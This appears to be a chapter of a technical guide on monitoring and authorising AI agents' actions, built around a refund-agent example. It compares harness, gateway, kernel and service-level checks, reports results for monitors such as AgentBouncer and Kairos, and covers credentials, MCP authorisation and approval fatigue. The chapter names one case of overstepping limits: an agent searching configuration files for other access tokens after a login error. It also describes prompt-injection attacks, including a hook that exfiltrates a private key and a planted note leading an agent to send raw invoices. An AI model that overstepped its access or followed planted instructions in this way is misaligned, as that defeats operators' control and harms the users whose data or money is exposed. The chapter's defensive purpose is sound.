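A rule against second refunds works only if every refund passes through the program that enforces the rule. Suppose the shop gives its agent a seventh tool, `run_script`, for preparing reports. If a script requests a refund directly from the payment service without calling `issue_refund`, a monitor that checks only calls to that tool will miss it.

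### Three requirements from 1972

The US Air Force had a similar problem when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, because any of them could run a program written to take control of it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor. This mechanism compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

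1. It must be tamper-proof, because a program that could alter the mechanism could remove its own limits.
2. It must always run. Any program exempt from the checks becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

A Honeywell computer of the time failed the second requirement. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but lifted this limit for most of the operating system, which also did work on the user's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would not have helped, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely. CSF Tools' *AC-25* shows that the US government's catalogue of security controls still uses nearly the same three requirements.

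### Four places for a check

The shop could check the agent's actions in the harness, in a gateway before the tool servers, in the operating system of the computer that runs the agent's tools, or in the service that receives the request.

| Place | What it sees | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The tool's name, its arguments and the conversation | What a tool or script does once it has started | Developers must build the check into each agent's software |
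| Gateway | The full content of the calls that pass through it | Anything that takes another route | Operators must route every tool server through it |
| Operating system | Files, programs and connections used on that computer | The purpose of an operation, and anything that happens on other computers | It produces many records, some from unrelated programs |
| Receiving service | Every request that reaches it, however the agent produced it | The conversation, and the agent's actions elsewhere | Every service needs its own check |

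None of the four automatically meets all three requirements. A check in the harness can be short enough to test thoroughly, but it isn't tamper-proof if the agent's scripts can change the harness's files. A gateway on a separate computer is better protected, but some actions may not pass through it. The operating system's kernel, its central part, handles almost everything a program does to files and networks, but it is far too large to test completely.

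The payment service comes closest to meeting the second requirement for refunds, since no refund can happen without it. However, it can't check whether the carrier lost the parcel unless someone sends it that information.

### What guardscope measured

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can turn into an action. For several arrangements of checks, they worked out which routes would always pass a check:

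| Position of the check | Routes always checked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| Gateway for web-based tool servers | 1 |
| Gateway for all tool servers | 3 |
| Harness | 5 |
| Harness and a gateway for web-based tool servers | 5 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 |

These figures exclude routes whose coverage depends on how the operator sets up the system. Adding a gateway to the harness gives more information about the same calls but covers no more routes. The kernel covers the most routes but gives the least information about what each action means. For example, it might record that a program opened a file but not which tool call led to it.

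To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 fixed actions through real products and compared each product's log with an independent record from the kernel. The results matched the analysis for the kinds of action they tested. But the actions used only four of the 15 routes, so most of the table is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

A product may also check fewer actions than its position allows. The kernel-level product checked only seven of the 15 test actions because it didn't monitor every kind of operation. "Checked" here means only that an action reached the check, so a badly written rule could still have allowed it.

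### How AgentBouncer checks system calls

A call to a named tool can have hidden effects, just as a shell command can. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of a tool called `validate_patch`, which correctly checks whether a proposed code change is well formed but also deletes a system file that holds group passwords. The call and its result both look normal, so a check that reads only those cannot detect the deletion.

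AgentBouncer therefore checks system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel to open files, start other programs or connect to a network. It handles them as follows:

1. When a tool makes a relevant system call, the kernel pauses it and passes the details to AgentBouncer. Network requests go through a proxy, which can usually read the address and content even if the traffic is encrypted.
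2. AgentBouncer looks for an earlier decision on the same request in the current task.
3. If there is none, it consults 60 fixed permissions for common needs, such as running standard system programs.
4. It then checks whether the model has already approved a whole folder or group of web addresses that includes this one.
5. If the request is still undecided, it asks a language model whether the operation is necessary for the task and safe. The model must refuse unsafe operations. The less clearly necessary an operation is, the surer the model has to be that it is safe.

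A refused operation fails with a permission error, but the rest of the tool can continue. In the example, AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent still received the result of its check and finished the task.

Because of the fixed permissions and stored decisions, the model made only 7.8 of the 28,167 decisions in an average programming task. Those took 25 seconds and cost less than half a cent. Joos and Pradel calculate that sending nearly all the decisions to the model would have taken 25.5 hours and cost about 13 dollars per task.

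### AgentBouncer's results

Joos and Pradel combined each of 85 harmful goals with four ways of attacking a programming agent, for 340 attacks. They also ran the agent on 85 ordinary tasks without an attack. GPT-5.6 Luna served as both the agent and the model that judged system calls.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Harmless tool calls that failed because of the protection |
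|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | – |
| Fixed rules on tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| Safety model that judges each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| Monitor that reacts after each operation | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |
| AgentBouncer without its model | 0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |

The differences in completed tasks among the unprotected agent, AgentBouncer and the monitor that reacts afterwards could easily be chance. AgentBouncer and that monitor differ much more in their results against attacks, partly because of timing. In 24 attacks, the monitor stopped the program only after it had done all the intended damage.

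Without its model, AgentBouncer blocked every attack but also kept the agent from saving its work. Adding the model let ordinary work continue, but 36 attacks succeeded. Most of these involved a step that wasn't clearly harmful on its own, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. Attacks that planted a justification in the task description succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 7% for the others, so such justifications may influence the model's decisions.

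AgentBouncer increased the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds. That may be acceptable for a programming job that runs unattended, but customers would notice it in a chat. The study tested only one agent program. Each attack followed a fixed design, so the results don't show how AgentBouncer would perform against an attacker who studied its decisions.

### How Kairos holds effects

AgentBouncer has to decide on an operation before its consequences are known. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can postpone the decision. The agent runs in a microVM, a small virtual computer with its own kernel, and Kairos runs outside it. File changes and network requests have to pass through Kairos before they can affect the shared working folder or another computer, so a tool call and a script produce the same kinds of event at the boundary.

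For each effect, Kairos can take one of three decisions:

- It refuses the effect if one of the operator's rules forbids it.
- It releases the effect if the values that steer it, such as the recipient, came from trusted sources and the destination may receive the data.
- Otherwise it defers the decision to a person, another program or a language model.

Suppose a programming agent follows an online guide that tells it to install a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a version of the project. Many projects use hooks, but this one comes from an untrusted page. Kairos puts the hook in a temporary copy of the project folder and lets the agent continue there. When the agent saves a version, the hook runs and tries to send a private key to an outside address. Kairos blocks the request. The model that reviews the deferred change then has evidence against the hook and discards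 it before it reaches the real project.

The delay is possible because the agent can use the temporary copy. For a request that changes something elsewhere, Kairos can return a stand-in reply and hold the real request. If the agent needs the actual reply, as it does from `check_shipment`, Kairos has to decide at once.

A held refund would be harder to manage than a held file. The agent might write the confirmation email because the stand-in reply reported success, even though no money had moved. The prototype can hold only one group of related effects at a time, so it would resolve the refund before the email. If it refused the refund, it would notify the agent, but it couldn't remove the false report of success from the model's context. Atomix also delays irreversible effects, but its developers have to write an adapter for each tool. Kairos can cover scripts and closed-source agents without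 changing them.

### Confinement and authorisation

Hempel and colleagues separate confinement from authorisation. Confinement means that no effect leaves the microVM until Kairos releases it, whatever the agent tries. Authorisation means releasing only the effects that the operator and user would want. The reference monitor's requirements apply to confinement, because its boundary is small enough to analyse. Nobody can test a language model on every possible request, so they don't let the model override a refusal by the fixed rules.

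The guarantee depends on the virtual machine, the host computer and the monitor working correctly, which Hempel and colleagues assume but don't prove. They also exclude the connection to the model provider from the guarantee, because the agent has to send its context to the provider.

They tested the decisions on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1. The second column of figures shows the share of ordinary tasks completed without attacks, and the third shows the share completed with attacks.

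| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

When Kairos refused everything its rules couldn't approve, attacks succeeded about as often, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks when there was no attack. As with AgentBouncer, the model mainly helped by letting legitimate work through. CaMeL's result is far below the 77% its developers reported for their main configuration, so the ranking may depend heavily on the agent model and test set-up.

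Kairos did less well on longer, open-ended tasks from another test. It reduced successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but task completion under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. The drop was larger when later steps depended on effects that Kairos was still holding. In a third test, where an attacker could rewrite each message over six rounds, attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases, versus 52.4% without protection. The attacks that worked used tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document.

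These benchmarks don't test the boundary. Their tools are simulations in memory, so Hempel and colleagues used an adapter to convert each simulated call into an event for Kairos. The results show how well Kairos made decisions when it received the right events, but they are little evidence of how well it would interpret a real agent's file and network activity. In separate timing tests on the real boundary, Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request, not counting the time the model takes to decide on deferred effects.

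### What a sandbox can prevent

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can use. Kairos's microVM and containers are examples. If the refund agent has no tool or script that needs the open internet, the shop can block all connections except those to its own gateway. In guardscope's tests, this kind of block stopped both direct connections that an ordinary gateway had missed.

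A sandbox can enforce such a limit whatever the agent's reason for connecting. It can't distinguish a justified refund from an unjustified one, because both use the permitted route to the payment service. It also can't undo the effects of anything already sent out.

Sandbox limits are hard to choose for an agent whose tasks vary. A programming agent may need to change a settings file for one task but not for another. Always blocking the change makes the first task fail, and always allowing it adds unnecessary risk to the second. The refund agent's tasks are much more alike, so strict fixed limits suit it better.

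### Credentials that limit the damage

The shop should also assume that some check will eventually fail. A credential that permits only a few actions for a short time limits what can happen next. If it allows refunds of up to *a* dollars each, at most *r* times an hour, and expires after *h* hours, the largest possible loss is

*L* = *a* × *r* × *h*

| What the credential allows | Largest loss |
|---|---|
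| Refunds of up to 50 dollars, 60 an hour, for 24 hours | 72,000 dollars |
| The same refunds for 10 minutes | 500 dollars |
| One refund of up to 40 dollars for order A-1043 | 40 dollars |

With the last credential, the payment service would reject the planted request for 400 dollars even if the model, the harness and the gateway all let it through. Planted text could still cause a wrong refund of 40 dollars. The calculation also assumes the service enforces the limits and the agent can't obtain another credential.

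That second assumption needs care, since one of Anthropic's agents searched configuration files for other access tokens after a login error. The harness or gateway should keep the credential outside the model's context and the sandbox, and attach it only when forwarding an approved call. Another program should use the order record to decide what the credential allows, because the limits would give no protection if that program granted whatever the model requested.

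### What MCP authorisation provides

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes an optional way for servers to control access over HTTP. It builds on OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without receiving the user's password. Servers that run as local programs get their credentials from their surroundings instead. For a web-based payment server, the usual process is:

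1. The client, which is the part of the agent's application that talks to the server, sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and can list the scopes required. A scope is a named permission, such as `files:read`.
2. The client finds the authorisation server, which issues tokens, and sends the user there to sign in and approve the access.
3. The client receives an access token for that particular MCP server.
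4. It sends the token with every request. The MCP server must check that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this server.

The last check stops a token for the carrier's server from working at the payment company. MCP servers also must not pass such tokens on to other services. Since July 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes, clients have also had to keep credentials from different authorisation servers separate.

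The server can reject a call even if its token is valid. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the authorisation server establishes who the caller is and what permissions it has, while the MCP server also applies its own policy. A scope called `refunds:write` might allow payments in general, so the payment server would still need a rule that limits this agent to 40 dollars.

If the token lacks a scope, the server can specify the missing one, and the client can ask for a new token. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should request the earlier scopes again along with the new one, to keep access they still need. An agent that works for hours can therefore accumulate permissions. Clients may also receive refresh tokens, which let them obtain new access tokens without another sign-in. The Agentic AI Foundation presents both features as support for long-running agents.

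These features undermine narrow, short-lived permissions unless the authorisation server sets limits. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, describes access tokens in MCP as short-lived, but a short lifetime protects little if the client can renew the token all day. For refunds, the shop could require a new approval instead of letting the client renew the token.

### Can the service tell the agent from its user?

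When an MCP client acts for a user rather than for itself, its token represents access that the user approved. Suppose an employee uses an application with both a refund button and an agent. If the application uses the same token for both, the payment service can't tell from the token whether the employee pressed the button or the model wrote the call. The service can't rely on the client's name in the request either, because the protocol doesn't verify it.

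The shop can help the payment service distinguish the agent from employees by registering the agent as a separate client with its own credential. The service could then set a lower limit for the agent than for employees, record the agent's payments separately and withdraw its access without locking anyone else out.

A separate identity proves only that the shop lets this agent pay refunds. The service has to look up which customer the agent is serving in a source that the model can't change, such as the shop's login system.

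### When a permission goes out of date

A check can cover every action, reach the right answer and still fail to prevent harm if the facts change before the action. Suppose the shop has 100 dollars left for goodwill payments, and two agents each want to pay a customer 80 dollars:

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Sees 100 dollars and gets permission | – | 100 dollars |
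| 1 s | – | Sees 100 dollars and gets permission | 100 dollars |
| 5 s | Pays 80 dollars | – | 20 dollars |
| 6 s | – | Pays 80 dollars | −60 dollars |

Each permission was correct when the monitor gave it, but B's went out of date when A paid, and together the agents spent 160 dollars. The database recorded both payments, so this isn't a lost update.

Checking again just before the payment would shorten the gap without closing it, since both agents could repeat the check before either paid. The shop can close it by having the database compare and subtract in one indivisible step:

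```sql
UPDATE budgets
SET remaining = remaining - 80
WHERE name = 'goodwill' AND remaining >= 80;
```

No other change to this budget can happen between the comparison and the subtraction. A's request reduces the budget from 100 to 20 dollars and reserves 80 for its payment. When B's request for 80 dollars runs, only 20 remain, so the database changes nothing and the harness refuses the payment. The order of the agents doesn't matter, because a reservation succeeds only if the remaining amount stays at zero or above.

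If A's payment definitely fails, the shop can return the 80 dollars to the budget. After a timeout, it should keep the reservation until it knows whether the payment went through, because releasing the money early could let B spend it while A's request is still on its way. The reservation also needs an idempotency key, or a retry could reserve the money twice. These precautions can leave money unused for a while.

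AgentBouncer's stored decisions carry a similar risk. If it approves a script and another program then changes the file, the old approval still lets the new version start. AgentBouncer would check any new kind of file access or connection the changed script attempted, which limits the danger. In its tests, stored decisions accounted for 2 of the 36 successful attacks.

Reservations prevent overspending only if every goodwill payment requires one. If each harness made its own reservation but the payment service accepted requests without one, a script could still spend money that an agent had reserved. The payment service should therefore refuse any goodwill payment that doesn't come with a valid, unused reservation for the same amount.

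## Should a person or a second model approve calls?

The shop's rules can allow a refund that a sensible employee would hold back. Suppose the carrier lists the lamp as lost but adds a note that a driver has just found it. The rules and the agent's credential both allow a 40-dollar refund, but waiting a day might make it unnecessary. Catching this takes judgement, so the harness has to send the call to an employee or a second language model for review before running it.

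### Why approval prompts become a habit

An approval prompt shows a person the agent's next call and asks them to allow or reject it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The person can catch errors that no rule covers. But most requests are routine, so approving them is nearly always harmless, and reading each one interrupts other work. After enough harmless requests, people may approve without reading, which is known as approval fatigue.

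*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. A person can carefully consider each action if a guard sends them five a day, but probably not if it sends five hundred.

Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything. For these people, a second model would add review where there is now none.

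### What a 97% approval rate shows

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and in August it gave the figure as 97%. Neither rate proves carelessness, because most of the requests may have been safe. Suppose 1,000 prompts include 30 dangerous commands:

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands refused | Safe commands refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt and makes no mistakes | 30 of 30 | 0 of 970 | 97% |
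| Refuses 3% of prompts at random | About 1 of 30 | About 29 of 970 | 97% |

Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe commands. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. This shows that users are willing to say no, but people also reject plans because they prefer a different design, so the gap doesn't measure how well they look for danger. To measure that, researchers have to plant dangerous requests and count how many people refuse them.

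### What reviewers need to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 80 unpaid volunteers. In one scenario, the user told an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Text planted in a supplier's note led the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv` and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all looked right, so a prompt that showed only this call couldn't reveal the problem.

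Each volunteer used one of four screens and judged 12 requests, half of them malicious:

| What the screen showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

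The last screen quoted the user's restriction and showed the exact call, and two sentences explained that the attachment came from the raw invoices and would go to the auditor. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with this screen than with the log, but the difference could be chance, since the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form.

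Even with the best screen, volunteers approved about a quarter of the malicious requests. About half the requests they saw were attacks, so they had more reason to be suspicious than an employee who sees one attack a month.

Approval prompts from programming agents often contain too little information for users to judge the call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found uninformative prompts in 31, such as a request to run `python3 setup.py` with no sign of what the script would do. In 80 of the 290 reports, including some of those 31, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically.

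Sometimes there is no agreed answer to whether an action is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode gives most of these decisions to a classifier, a second model that judges whether to allow a call. As Anthropic's *Permission modes* and the company's earlier engineering account describe it, a call goes through these steps:

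1. **Fixed rules.** The user's own rules can allow a call, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends rules that would let the agent run any code it likes, such as one that approves every Python command.
2. **Low-risk calls.** Most reads, and edits to files in the project's folder, go ahead without review. Programmers can usually inspect and reverse such edits later.
3. **A quick decision.** The classifier judges nearly everything else. It answers with a single token, yes or no, and has instructions to block when in doubt.
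4. **A slower decision.** If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons before it decides.
5. **After a refusal.** The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In the original design, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, because the explanations could persuade it to approve a call and planted text in the results could mislead it. Anthropic acknowledges a drawback: the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a search or made it up. A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

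The classifier also has to decide what the user has agreed to. According to Anthropic, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a shared history of changes, but "force-push this branch" does. Some blocks, such as the one against sending private data outside, stay in place whatever the user writes.

The shop couldn't copy this design unchanged. In its chat, the "user" is the customer, who may not be entitled to the refund. The classifier also wouldn't see the carrier's reply, which is the main evidence that the parcel is lost. Claude Code lets a developer's program attach a trusted note to a result for the classifier, and the shop could pass on the status "lost" in the same way, without the customer's delivery instructions. But unless the shop also passed on the driver's note, the classifier would approve the unnecessary refund.

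OpenAI's Auto-review uses a similar division of work. Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 went to this reviewer, which refused seven. The main agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in three. With manual approval, Codex would have asked the user 720 times. The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of over-eager behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers misled it into approving commands, and that it doesn't guarantee security.

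### The tests of March 2026

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. The table shows the first stage alone and the complete classifier:

| Stage | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked (10,000) | Over-eager actions missed (52) | Synthetic data thefts missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The ordinary calls came from the company's own employees. The quick decision alone would have blocked about 850 of them, while the complete classifier blocked about 40. The slower decision prevents most needless interruptions, but it lets through some dangerous calls that the quick one would have stopped.

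The classifier missed about nine of the 52 over-eager actions, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30% for the true miss rate. The company also tuned the first stage on this set, which may make the 6.6% look better than it should. The data thefts were artificial, so the 5.7% shows how the classifier handles those particular designs, many of which disguised the theft.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user may have approved a similar action earlier without meaning to approve the next one. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who skip permission checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

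### Why an outside test found far more misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, which led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

The requests made the user's goal clear but left the target, the extent of the change or the risk open. They therefore mainly tested how well the classifier judged what the user had consented to, which was also the cause of most misses in Anthropic's test. The company's 52 actions came from everyday work, where some instructions are clearer. Ambiguity also led to more needless refusals. The classifier blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it judged, compared with 0.4% of ordinary calls in Anthropic's test.

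Ji and colleagues see no contradiction between the two results, which they describe as measurements of different workloads. How often auto mode fails for a user depends partly on how precisely that user writes. Both tests covered auto mode as it was in early 2026. The March classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since made Claude Sonnet 5 the default.

### People against the classifier

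In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison. The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The published counts imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
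|---|---|---|
| The tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so asking them to check everything the classifier had approved would have added very little protection.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. The company doesn't report whether it randomized when each dangerous command appeared, so testers who answered many prompts may also have differed from the others in how carefully they read.

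Several features of the study make it hard to apply the 13.6% to other people. Anthropic describes the participants as professional testers in its text but as paid developers in a chart caption, and doesn't report how experienced they were. They worked in a test environment, and the planted command never ran even when they approved it. They had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than usual, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

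The company published no examples of the commands and no figures for how many safe requests the testers and the classifier refused. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% on the measure the company reported. The March test makes it unlikely that auto mode got its score this way, but the two tests used different versions and commands.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the comparison to justify making auto mode the default from 14 August, first on its individual and team plans. Auto mode makes it practical to leave Claude running for hours, which increases use of the models Anthropic sells. The company also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the counts wrong, and a gap of 75 percentage points is far too large to be chance, but that interest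 is a reason to want an independent group to repeat the experiment.

The company's other evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In a commissioned test of prompt injection, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average even without auto mode or any other added safeguard, so the test can't show how much the classifier adds.

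In a blog note on the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but asks for more independent confirmation. He doubts any classifier could stop an agent from following a package's ordinary-looking setup instructions if one step installs malware.

### When the model asks a person

A classifier can also pass only suspicious calls to a person, who should then have more attention for each one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

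| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and passed on the rest | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person set four standing rules beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to people, but they approved 46% of them. So fewer prompts didn't lead to better decisions, though 18 short prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 standing rules, so the rules settled little in advance. Participants then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions referred back to them.

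Some of these approvals may have been sensible. In the group with model review, 84% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task hadn't included but a traveller might welcome. The participants were playing the assistant's owner, who is free to extend the task. But a shop employee who approves refunds has to follow the shop's policy, so approving a refund outside that policy would be a mistake.

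### Approving calls, plans or only irreversible actions

The shop can also reduce the number of decisions by changing what it asks employees to approve. Suppose it handles 500 complaints a day, each with six calls that end in a refund and an email. At 33 seconds per decision, the median time with Hossain and colleagues' best screen, the work would be:

| What an employee approves | Decisions per day | Time per day |
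|---|---|---|
| Every call | 3,000 | 27.5 hours |
| Every payment and every email | 1,000 | 9.2 hours |
| One plan per complaint | 500 | 4.6 hours |
| Only refunds over 50 dollars, if they are 5% of the total | 25 | 14 minutes |

A plan shows how the steps fit together, which an approval prompt for a single call can't do. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent first explores the project without editing it and then proposes its changes. The user can send the plan back, or approve it and choose between auto mode and manual approval for the edits. The refund agent could make its four reads and then propose to pay 40 dollars and send an email. If the screen also showed the carrier's full reply, the employee could notice the driver's note and decide to wait.

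Approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. The harness would have to compare each later call with the approved order number, amount and recipient, and ask for approval again if anything differed. The approval should also lapse if the facts it was based on change, for example if the parcel arrives.

Employees can give each decision the most attention if they are asked to approve only irreversible actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes commercial versions of this idea. OpenAI's web agent Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has argued that people should review only actions with a high impact or an uncertain outcome.

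This approach depends on choosing the right actions for approval. A read changes no data, but if the agent opens the wrong customer's record, the shop can't take the address back before the agent writes its next message. The harness should also compare the 50-dollar threshold with the total refunded on an order, so that splitting a refund doesn't avoid approval.

Some users stop approving calls in advance and step in when they notice a problem. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, an Anthropic study found that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A programmer can stop an agent partway through a long series of edits and restore the files. But in the shop example a refund takes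 three seconds, so an employee who waited for a visible mistake would usually be too late.
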